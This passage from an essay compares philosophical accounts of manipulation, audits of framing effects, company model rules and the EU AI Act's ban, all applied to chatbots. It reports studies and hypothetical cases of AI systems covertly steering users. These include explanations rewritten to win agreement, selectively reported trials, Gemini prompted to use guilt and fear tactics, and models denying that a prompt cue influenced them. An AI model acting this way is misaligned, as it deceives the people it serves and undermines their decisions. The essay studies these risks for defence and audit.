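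| Survival wording | A hospital's chatbot says that 90 of 100 patients survive surgery, never that 10 die | More patients then choose surgery, which the doctors sincerely think best |

### Influence the person cannot see

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally affects someone's decision without their knowing, or keeps them from noticing by undermining assumptions they can usually rely on.

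Susser and colleagues use two examples to show that people can be manipulated even when what they are told is true and the outcome is good. Suppose a man loves martinis but should not drink, and his friends show him the finest ones. He knows what they are doing, so they have tempted him without manipulating him. Now suppose other friends, who know he worries about his weight, post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He stays sober, which he agrees is the better choice. Susser and colleagues say that these friends have manipulated him, because they secretly influenced his decision.

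The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can say what must be visible for an influence not to be hidden. If a government puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues reply that people can roughly guess the warnings' purpose. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers. By this standard, a user needn't know how a language model works, but she can usually assume that an explanation gives the system's own reasons, and a rewritten explanation exploits that assumption.

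Open manipulation is a harder problem for this view. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice books a trip to New York, and her father tries to make her feel guilty by repeatedly telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She cancels. Her father doesn't have to hide anything, yet this looks like manipulation. Susser and colleagues answer that a person who knows about a guilt trip either can't resist it, which makes it coercion, or can, in which case bad reasons have moved her. This keeps their definition consistent, but it treats the father's guilt trip much like a weak argument, even though the guilt trip seems wrong in a way that a weak argument is not.

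Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. A car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride by inviting him to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the car. On the hidden-influence view, this is not manipulation if the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman has behaved the same way. Susser and colleagues partly answer this objection. They accept that manipulation has to succeed, but they also define manipulative practices as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. That lets them criticize the salesman in either case. The concept of manipulative practices is also more useful for judging a chatbot that gives the same answer to thousands of people, only some of whom will see through it.

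### Influence that goes around reason

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, the definition fits subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message changes behavior without any thought, but it leaves out exaggeration and guilt trips, because their targets still deliberate. If bypassing reason means any influence that is not rational, the definition becomes too broad, covering graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and even dressing well for a job interview.

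Some philosophers have responded by dropping the idea of bypassing. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator uses people's ability to reason, and intentionally interferes with their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. The victim may then do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. The rewritten explanation fits this account well, because a user could think hard about the person's occupation and reach a correct prediction for reasons that had little to do with why the system made it.

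The encyclopedia's remaining objection is that "reasons" can mean several things, including the reasons a person actually has, the reasons she believes she has, and moral reasons. For medical advice, the patient's priorities seem the natural standard, although a chatbot often has to guess what they are.

Sunstein's own definition has a similar difficulty. He calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection, but "sufficiently" leaves open how much it ought to do so. He also thinks that hidden manipulation might be justified to save a kidnapping victim. Susser and colleagues point out that if deceiving the kidnapper is justified, the deception presumably engaged his reflection as much as it ought to have, and so would not count as manipulation.

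### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In 1996 Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. The last ideal applies to emphasis framing, which can give a true fact more attention than it deserves.

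Noggle judges an attempt to influence someone by the influencer's own standards, so a designer who sincerely believes a false claim and builds a chatbot to argue for it is mistaken but not manipulative. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the resulting belief or emotion is in fact faulty. By that test, a company could manipulate people while meaning well. This gives users more protection, but when experts disagree, it is harder to settle whether the company manipulated anyone.

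Pressure is the main difficulty for this account. A teenager can nag his parents for a new phone without creating any false belief or inappropriate emotion in them. Noggle's reply, the "Mistake Account" of 2025, is that such pressure gets people to act against their own better judgment, which is also a mistake. According to the encyclopedia, it remains to be seen whether this will convince people. But parents who buy the phone to get a quiet evening may have judged correctly that the quiet is worth the money.

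Susser and colleagues also use the martini examples against Noggle. They argue that the friends with the martinis encourage a desire the man has no good reason to satisfy but don't manipulate him, while the friends with the articles manipulate him into a better decision. A defender of Noggle could deny that the friends with the articles manipulate him. The articles were accurate and relevant, so it is hard to say what those friends did wrong apart from the secrecy. Whether secrecy alone is enough to make influence manipulative is also the main issue with questions whose designers already know the answer.

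### Not caring whether people see the reasons

On Klenk's own account, manipulation depends on why the influencer chose a method. An influencer who uses a method to get someone to do, think or feel something acts manipulatively if they disregard whether it reveals to that person any reasons they have to do so. Roughly, the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk first called this careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he now prefers "indifference" because "carelessness" suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care.

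Klenk's account covers both the open guilt trip and the car salesman, whether or not the buyer sees through him. It also covers many other influences, since parents often get small children to do things without showing them why, and sellers rarely choose an advertisement for the reasons it reveals. Klenk accepts this result because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. His reply is consistent, but it means his account can only identify influences worth examining, and we need a further argument to decide which ones wrong someone.

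Klenk's account may also miss one-sided honesty. A designer might sincerely want migraine patients to see every reason to take a drug, and so have the chatbot report only favorable trials. He cares about revealing reasons to take the drug but neglects the reasons against it. Klenk's definition doesn't mention reasons against, though patients need both to decide well.

### Four factors for AI systems

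An AI system may learn to steer people without anyone planning it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four factors that a definition of manipulation by such systems might use, and describes the problems with each.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues describe checking for this incentive by drawing the causal path from the system's action to its reward and seeing whether a change in the person lies on it. Suppose a company rewards its system whenever users agree with a prediction. The path then runs from the criteria shown, through the user's agreement, to the reward, so the system has an incentive to show whatever criteria produce agreement. Rewarding only correct predictions would remove this path. But a system may not act on an incentive,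 and it can also learn manipulative habits without one by imitating human-written text.

A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. This criterion separates systematic patterns from accidents, but researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. One possible sign is that a system changes its methods when circumstances change but still influences people in the same way.

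Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Users may not know how the system was trained, how it makes decisions, or even that it is operating. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the same kinds of unawareness matter in every setting. They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, so the guilt-trip objection to Susser and colleagues' view applies to theirs too.

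Whether an AI system has harmed someone by changing their views depends on what would have happened otherwise, since people's views also change without AI. Many changes are good, and a system that teaches mathematics would be useless if it didn't change its students' beliefs. Students can also consent to that influence. Judging whether a change in someone's politics has harmed them is much more contentious.

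Carroll and colleagues don't combine the factors into a definition, so the factors are of limited use for judging whether a single answer is manipulative. But each one suggests something a developer could change or measure.

### The five cases compared

The table gives each account's most natural verdict, with the motives stated at the start. The last column covers only covertness and harm, because incentive and intent depend on how a system came to behave as it does.

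| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason, taken literally | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Indifference to reasons | Covertness and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a logical gap | No | No | No | No | Little of either |
| Rewritten explanation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Covert; harmful if it hides an error |
| Selected facts | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | Covert; harmful if the drug is useless |
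| Leading question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covert and harmful |
| Survival wording | Yes | Disputed | Probably not | Yes | Covert; harm disputed |

The question about video games is not manipulative under any of the accounts. A user can easily guess why a chatbot asks whether one player proves anything, and the designers chose the question because it leads her to a reason. The leading question to the witness is manipulative under all of them. She comes to remember the car without examining the suggestion, her belief is false, and the operator knows that she has no reason to hold it.

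Taken literally, the test of bypassing reason gives a different result from the other tests when applied to the rewritten explanation. The user reasons consciously about occupation, so the explanation doesn't bypass her judgment. But she has a false belief about what the system relied on, and the company chose the explanation because it would produce agreement.

In the migraine trials example, the user again reasons from what she reads, and every statement is true. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone tries to keep a friend off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. The drug's maker wants patients to be confident whatever the trials showed, so it is trying to produce a faulty belief even if the drug works. On Klenk's account, whether this is manipulation depends on whether the maker would have been just as happy to use a celebrity endorsement, as a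 company that only wants sales probably would.

The accounts disagree most about survival wording. The hospital uses this wording because it leads more patients to choose surgery, through an effect they are unlikely to notice, so it counts as manipulation for Susser and colleagues and for Klenk. It probably does not under Noggle's 1996 definition. If the doctors believe that patients worry too much about dying in the operation, they are trying to move attention to where they think it belongs. By Hanna's standard, the verdict could differ between patients. For a patient who most wants to attend a wedding next spring, the immediate risk of the operation may deserve all the attention she would have given it without that wording.

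The motives also matter more than the table suggests. Suppose nobody asked for the rewritten explanation, and the system learned to produce it because users gave such explanations higher ratings. A user would read the same text and form the same false belief. But Susser and colleagues count hidden influence as manipulation only if someone intended it to be hidden, so on their account no one has manipulated her. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests asking instead whether the influence is non-accidental. That condition would cover a system that regularly adjusts its reasons to suit its users, but not one that did so once by chance.

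### If no frame is neutral

A doctor can report results as survival, mortality or both, but a doctor who gives both must still put one first. If people can't avoid framing, perhaps there is nothing wrong with doing it on purpose.

Richard Thaler and Sunstein made this argument about nudges in their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge is a feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes what they do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. In their best-known example, a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and customers tend to take what is easiest to reach. The manager will influence them whatever she does, so Thaler and Sunstein think she may as well make it easier to eat well.

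The need for some frame doesn't justify choosing a particular one for its power to sway people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a story about a man named Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse deliberately knocking his rival off the train.

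A nudge leaves people free to choose any option. But Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that when a nudge works by something other than rational persuasion, it reduces people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. The patient can still refuse surgery after hearing only about survivors, but the hospital has used a quirk of her judgment to make refusal less likely.

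In *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), Neil Levy argues that nudges often give people reasons rather than bypassing their reasoning, because putting an option first or making it the default works as an implicit recommendation. This fits the evidence that speakers' wording reveals what they expect and prefer. For example, a patient can correctly infer from "90 survive" that the doctors favor surgery.

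Levy's argument doesn't cover a chatbot that uses survival figures for every operation, because that wording doesn't convey a recommendation. Even where the wording reflects the doctors' view, the patient may take it to mean that the operation is unusually safe, which is a different claim. The hospital could avoid both problems by giving the survival and death rates together and adding that its doctors recommend surgery. It would still have to choose which figure to give first, but the patient could question the recommendation.

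Because no frame is neutral, nobody can demand a neutral one. But we can still ask whether a designer had a good reason for the frame they chose, and whether a fairer one was available with few drawbacks.

### Asking when you already know the answer

A system that uses AI-framed questioning judges an argument before asking about it, so its question may look like a disguised way of stating that judgment.

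The question certainly steers the user, in the neutral sense. A teacher who asks her students for seven times eight also knows the answer, and they know that she does. A chatbot's user may be less sure, and could take the question for an open inquiry when the system is trying to convince her. The philosopher Radim Belohrad, whom the encyclopedia quotes, holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from the real ones. By that standard, the deceptive part would be the system's pretense of not knowing the answer.

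A system could drop the pretense by telling users that it asks questions when it finds a possible flaw. But users would then know from each question that the system suspects a flaw, and questions may work partly because the system withholds its judgment. If it also asked about sound arguments, and told users so, they could no longer infer its judgment from the fact that it asked, and they would practice recognizing good arguments as well as bad ones.

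How the system responds to an unexpected answer also matters. Suppose the user replies that the stabbing was only an illustration, and that several large studies support the claim about games. A system that was testing the argument would consider the studies. If it instead kept rewording its question until she gave in, it would be wearing her down, even if it was right about the original argument. It may also be wrong, since it sometimes misjudges arguments and its designers know only what it concluded.

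### Would the influence survive disclosure?

Thaler and Sunstein propose limiting nudges with the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this principle, a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens. For an AI system, the test would be whether its developer could openly explain why the system framed an answer as it did.

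A stricter version of the test is whether the influence would still work after the explanation. In the migraine example, a user who trusts the report of three favorable trials becomes much less confident in the drug once she learns how the chatbot picks them, so much of the influence depended on her not knowing the rule. Telling a user why the chatbot asked about the violent player should change much less, because she can still see that one case doesn't support the conclusion.

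In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure in live conversations. They had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them toward a harmful objective. Someone who asked about managing money, for instance, might get nudges toward high-risk decisions. For 238 of the participants, an interface revealed the chatbot's methods. After the third reply, a notice warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and participants could open a reply to see the phrase responsible, the name of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.

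Participants rated how true a related statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those with the interface moved 78% less toward the chatbot's objective than those without it. They also considered the advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical.

This is strong evidence that much of the influence depended on concealment, or at least on the lack of a warning. It doesn't show that we can use disclosure to distinguish good influence from bad, because no group talked to an honest chatbot. Warning people that a chatbot could be manipulative might also make them reject sound advice, as Smith and colleagues recognize.

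The interface also took its labels from the chatbot's own plan, which named the tactic before each reply. A real interface for an ordinary chatbot would not have that plan, so it would have to detect tactics from the conversation alone before it could disclose them. When two of the researchers tried to do this for 100 replies, they agreed only moderately (κ between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs (κ between 0.01 and 0.11).

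Petrocchi, Tiribelli and Calvaresi (2025), in *Beyond Technical Transparency*, propose that models accompany their answers with explanations of the influence they exert. This would help if the explanations were accurate. But a company that rewrites explanations to win agreement could rewrite these too, so someone else would have to check them.

Testing whether an influence survives disclosure can give the wrong result even when the disclosure is accurate. One of Klenk's examples is Zaire, a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans for children, and she knows exactly how and why the advertisers chose her. The advertisements still make her doubt her decision, and Klenk considers their influence manipulative even though it survives full disclosure.

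The test can also classify good advice as manipulation. Suppose a health ministry builds a chatbot that gives accurate evidence about a vaccine, and a user who distrusts the ministry finds the evidence convincing. If she then learns who built the chatbot, she may dismiss everything it told her. Its influence would not survive the disclosure, even though it gave her good reasons. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly concludes that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation, but that relying on it sometimes backfires.

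Klenk also worries, on practical grounds, that if awareness is enough to end manipulation, governments may prefer to educate the public, which is politically easier than restraining manipulators. A patient who has just learned that she has cancer should not have to detect manipulation by the hospital's chatbot.

### What if the evidence pointed the other way?

The second test is whether the system would frame the matter with equal care if the evidence favored a different conclusion. The result doesn't depend on how users react. Klenk's account suggests a similar test, which is whether designers would have chosen a feature even if it had not revealed reasons to users.

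Testers can do this by keeping the user's question and the system's instructions the same, reversing the evidence, and comparing the answers. If four migraine trials favored the drug instead of six, an honest count would change from "six of ten" to "four of ten". The maker's chatbot would still report three favorable trials, so its answer would look the same whether or not the evidence supported the drug. Testers can also swap the survival figures for surgery and radiation and question the hospital's chatbot again. If it still described surgery by its survivors and radiation by its deaths, its wording would be favoring surgery regardless of the evidence.

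A chatbot can take equal care with two answers and still put more emphasis on one. It should urge someone with chest pain to call an ambulance even if a heart attack is unlikely, because waiting could be fatal. If the evidence pointed to a pulled muscle, it would have no reason to argue as forcefully for staying at home. A tester who compared only the tone of the two answers would wrongly accuse it of bias.

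The rewritten explanation, however, passes when it should fail. The system cites the user's favorite criteria whether it predicts a high income or a low one, so it treats both conclusions alike but misleads the user about its reasons each time. Disclosure is more likely to expose this, since a user who knows the system adjusts its explanations has little reason to be impressed when one matches her own thinking.

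Both tests miss some cases. A chatbot might work out which treatment the evidence supports, then repeatedly tell the patient how much her children will suffer if she refuses it. It tells her that it is doing this for her own good, and it would press just as hard for the other treatment if the evidence changed. She might give in while knowing exactly what it was doing, as Janice did when she canceled her trip.

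## How audits, company rules and law draw the line

Auditors, AI companies and regulators have to judge particular systems while philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is. They can start by measuring how much a frame changes people's conclusions, and whether those conclusions end up fitting the evidence better or worse.

### Measuring a frame's effect

Suppose an auditor wants to test how a chatbot should present the ten migraine trials, six of which favored the drug. She writes two answers that report all ten results. One starts with the six favorable trials and the other with the four unfavorable ones. She randomly assigns 200 people to each answer and asks whether the drug probably works. The framing effect is the difference between the shares who say yes:

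framing effect = p(yes | favorable first) − p(yes | unfavorable first)

The numbers in this example are invented. If 170 people in the first group say yes and 110 in the second, the effect is 85% − 55%, or 30 percentage points. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 to 39 points. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of only five points, the auditor might need around 1,600 people in each group.

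The difference shows that the order matters. To learn which order misleads, she also has to compare each group's answers with the conclusion that the full evidence supports. Readers who start out undecided should end up about 80% sure that the drug works, so the right answer is yes. In the first group, 15% got it wrong, compared with 45% in the second.

The auditor repeats the test with new readers and reversed evidence, because the first result doesn't show that favorable trials should always come first. This time only four of the ten trials favor the drug, so the right answer is no. She also adds a third answer that gives only the count.

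| Answer (invented results) | Say yes when six of ten trials are favorable | Say yes when four of ten are favorable | Correct on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable trials first | 85% | 60% | 62.5% |
| Unfavorable trials first | 55% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Count only | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Changing the order makes readers more or less likely to say yes whatever the trials found, so neither order is better for telling a drug that works from one that doesn't. The count does help, because readers' answers then follow the evidence. If the auditor had tested only the first set of trials, she would have ranked the favorable-first answer highest, at 85% correct.

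For a choice without a correct answer, such as between surgery and radiation, the auditor could instead look at what a group of people choose after reading both the survival and the death figures. An individual patient could still have good reasons to choose differently.

### Testing the model without readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often test models on their own. In a direction-flipped audit, they give a model the same choice with no cue, with a cue that favors option A, and with a matching cue that favors option B. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) used this method on models from five families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Some choices were about which group of people to save from death, some tested stereotypes about age and income, and others were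 everyday dilemmas. Most of the cues were single sentences, such as a statement that the user would prefer to save one of the groups.

The effect of a cue is how much more often the model chooses an option when the cue favors it than when there is no cue. Cues changed the models' choices by an average of 15.0 percentage points in the life-saving task, 17.7 in the stereotype questions and 12.3 in the dilemmas. Running the same prompts again without a cue changed the results by only 1.1 to 2.5 points, so chance explains little of the effect.

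Testing cues in both directions revealed patterns that testing only one would have missed. In the life-saving and stereotype tasks, a model was easier to push one way than the other in about 40% of the cases where it had shown no clear preference. Some cues also backfired. When DeepSeek had to choose between saving five young people and six old ones, it normally saved the larger group. It saved the young in six of eight trials when given a cue in favor of the old, and in five of eight when given a cue in favor of the young. An auditor who tried only the second cue would have thought the model was doing what the user wanted.

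These audits measure how a prompt influences a model, not how the model's answer influences a person. The models could reply only "A" or "B", so they didn't write any explanation that might persuade a reader. Comparing a chatbot's full answers after reversing the evidence can reveal wording that favors surgery whatever the figures are, but it can't show whether patients notice that wording or choose differently because of it. A single word might affect them more than a large change in the text.

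### Counting tactics and changed minds

Google DeepMind has tested both what a model does and how people respond. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe investment fund and a risky one, or a choice between two food supplements. They gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject.

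A third of the participants read cards that argued for one side. The others talked for at least five turns with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For half of these conversations, the instructions also told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics. For the rest, the instructions did not mention those tactics and told Gemini not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

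The researchers used another language model to search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and blaming another group. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't. So telling a model to argue for one side was enough to produce some manipulative replies, even when the instructions also told it not to deceive.

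Some participants started on the opposite side from the one the cards or Gemini argued for. The next table shows how many of them changed sides, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Subject | Read cards | Gemini, not told to use the tactics | Gemini, told to use the tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

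On policy and investment, Gemini changed more minds than the cards did. Instructing it to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, but did not significantly change how many people switched sides on either topic. The instruction clearly helped only with supplements. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to predict a model's influence. Participants were less likely to move toward Gemini's side after conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. Those appeals may have put people off, but this is a correlation, and Gemini may have used them more with people who were already resisting.

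The experiment also let participants act on their opinions with small amounts of what they believed was real money. In the investment task, 52% of those who had read cards put some of a bonus into their chosen strategy, compared with 60% and 62% in the two groups that had talked to Gemini. Donations to a policy group and spending on supplements did not differ significantly. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States, so a company can't assume that test results from one country will hold in another.

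The study has two gaps as a guide to judging frames. First, its eight tactics don't include selecting true facts, choosing their order or giving the number of survivors instead of deaths. A chatbot that calmly reported three favorable migraine trials would get a perfect score. Second, every group received one-sided information, so there was no balanced chatbot for comparison. The results therefore can't show how much of Gemini's influence came from manipulation and how much from good arguments or the conversation itself, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call this outcome "persuasive efficacy".

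Participants did not reliably notice the one-sidedness. When they rated how balanced and objective Gemini had been from 1 to 5, the average in the policy conversations was 3.7 without the instruction to manipulate and 3.5 with it. Both scores are above the midpoint, although Gemini had argued for one side throughout. A company that relied on users to report biased answers would miss many of them.

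### The rules companies give their models

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should influence people. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) states that it will not allow them to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. The section "Seek the truth together" covers framing more directly. OpenAI wants its models to help users make their own decisions, be objective by default, and avoid steering users with an agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or selectively emphasizing or omitting viewpoints.

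Even a model built without an agenda might serve the interests of a business that uses it. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can give them instructions that take priority over the user's, and much of the Model Spec consists of defaults they can change. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not see these instructions and may have different goals from the business that wrote them. If a drug's maker tells its chatbot to discuss only favorable trials, the default of objectivity may not protect the patient. The ban on manipulation still applies, but someone has to decide whether leaving out the other trials counts as manipulation.

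OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules behind ChatGPT's behavior, and encourages other businesses to do the same but does not require it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company also promises not to use its hidden instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, and to design answers to benefit the user rather than to raise revenue.

Anthropic's rules for its Claude models are more specific about true statements that mislead. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, Claude must never try to create a false impression, including through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading framing. Citing only the three favorable migraine trials would break this rule, even though each trial is real. Claude may still choose what to emphasize to be compassionate, as a doctor might when giving bad news. Businesses can restrict what Claude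 does for their users, but they can't turn it against those users' basic interests.

The constitution also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. This resembles asking whether an influence would survive disclosure, and it has a similar weakness, because a model that doesn't recognize its own influence won't be reluctant to disclose it. The rule would not stop a chatbot that habitually describes every operation by how many patients survive, but an audit with reversed evidence could still find the pattern.

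OpenAI admits that the models it has released do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The experiments on gain and loss wording also suggest that models do not fully follow these rules, since GPT-5 changed its advice in about a third of cases when only the wording of a probability changed. This inconsistency is not evidence of an agenda, but it can still give a patient a more discouraging answer. Gemini's behavior in the DeepMind study suggests that a model told not to deceive people may still use some manipulative tactics, at least when it is also told to win them over.

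Companies also correct framing problems after release. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update that reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of ChatGPT's answers. In August 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when, for example, a patient's question assumes something untrue. The notes give no figures for how often either problem occurred before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how often the models behave as the company intends.

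### What European law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans selling, putting into service or using certain manipulative AI systems. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if a case meets all four of its conditions.

The first is that the system uses subliminal techniques, which people are not conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Falsifying an explanation to win agreement clearly fits. The wording of a survival rate is harder to classify, because patients can see every word but are unaware of how the wording affects them.

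The second condition is that the technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behavior. Because an effect is enough, a regulator need not prove that the company wanted the distortion. The Act's preamble adds that nobody needs to have intended the harm either. When a system has learned during training to steer people, this makes the law easier to apply than accounts of manipulation that depend on someone's intentions. But the first condition includes the word "purposefully", so a company could still argue that its system arrived at a technique by accident.

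Third, the distortion must come from appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, and must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A framing experiment could provide evidence of this. If 85% of patients choose a drug after reading about three favorable trials and 43% choose it after reading about all ten, the selection of trials probably changed many patients' decisions, although the experiment can't show whose.

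The last condition is that the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, someone else or a group. The preamble mentions serious effects on physical health, mental health and financial interests. Akbulut and colleagues contrast this emphasis on outcomes with their own approach, which treats an attempt to manipulate as harmful in itself, even if it fails, because it interferes with people's reasoning. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the Act, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results.

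The European Commission issued guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They are not binding, but regulators are likely to follow them. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which roughly means persuasion that is open about its aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them free to evaluate it. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. The ban does not cover a chatbot that urges someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, however forcefully it does so.

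The table applies the conditions to the five cases from the previous section, with the second and third combined. These are plausible readings, and a court could disagree with any of them.

| Case | Manipulative or deceptive technique | Distorted, uninformed decision | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a logical gap | No | No | No |
| Rewritten explanation | Yes | Yes, if the user would have decided otherwise | No for a guess about someone's income; possibly for a prediction of reoffending |
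| Selected facts | Probably | Yes | No if the drug is cheap and harmless; yes if it causes liver damage |
| Leading question | Yes | Yes | Yes, if false testimony sends someone to prison |
| Survival wording | Disputed | Disputed | Hard to show |

The leading question meets every condition if police use it on a real witness. The witness may suffer little, but the Act also counts harm to another person, here the defendant. The same applies to a rewritten explanation that persuades a judge to keep someone in prison. If the same system only makes a user more confident about a stranger's salary, it deceives the user just as much but doesn't meet the Act's harm condition.

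With the migraine drug, the result depends on facts about the drug that are unrelated to the chatbot's answer. Two companies could use the same misleading selection of information, and only the one whose pill damages the liver would break the ban. The survival wording is the hardest case to bring under the ban, because surgery is an accepted treatment that the doctors recommend in good faith, and a patient who dies in the operation might have chosen it anyway.

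The harm condition keeps regulators from policing every advertisement, but it also makes it hard for them to act against small losses spread over many people. If a chatbot persuades a million patients to spend €20 each on a useless pill, they lose €20 million in total, though no single patient loses much. Akbulut and colleagues cite such accumulation as one reason to measure effects that fall short of significant harm. The Act does mention harm to groups, so a regulator could argue for judging harm by the total loss. Even if a case fails under Article 5, the practice may still break other laws. EU consumer law, for example, prohibits sellers from misleading people by leaving out information they need.

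### Notes that explain an answer's influence

Both the guidelines and the company rules emphasize openness, but a user usually sees only the answer. Petrocchi and colleagues propose explaining influence through "explanatory metadata", layers of notes attached to the answer. They base the idea on Klenk's account of manipulation and distinguish four types of note: informative, justificatory, causal and precautionary.

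To illustrate with the three favorable migraine trials, an informative note might state that the answer covers three trials out of ten. A justificatory note could give the reason for choosing them, and a causal note could explain that people who read only favorable results tend to become too confident. A precautionary note might advise the patient to ask about the other seven before deciding. The informative note gives the patient a fact she can use immediately, while the causal note describes a bias she may not know how to correct for.

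The model may also be unable to write accurate notes. After some of the choices in their audit, Blandfort and colleagues asked models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and whether it had succeeded. In 78% of the cases where a cue had significantly backfired, the model identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. GPT-5.2 did this often, whereas DeepSeek usually admitted that the cue had pushed it the other way. These answers were about influence on the models themselves, and models might find it easier or harder to describe their influence on a reader. Either way, sounding frank is not evidence that a note is correct.

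Some notes don't depend on the model's self-knowledge. A separate program could count how many of the available trials an answer mentions, or check whether the answer reports deaths as well as survivors. The company could disclose that a drug's maker wrote the chatbot's instructions. Notes about how a frame affects readers would need experiments like the auditor's, because only a comparison between readers can show that effect.

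Petrocchi and colleagues present their proposal as a preliminary framework that others could use to develop ways to measure and limit influence, and it has not yet been tested with users. The closest evidence comes from the interface that labeled a manipulative chatbot's tactics and greatly reduced its influence. Researchers testing the notes should attach them to both balanced and selective answers, then ask patients whether the drug works. If the notes made patients doubt both kinds of answer equally, patients would be no better at telling which drugs work.
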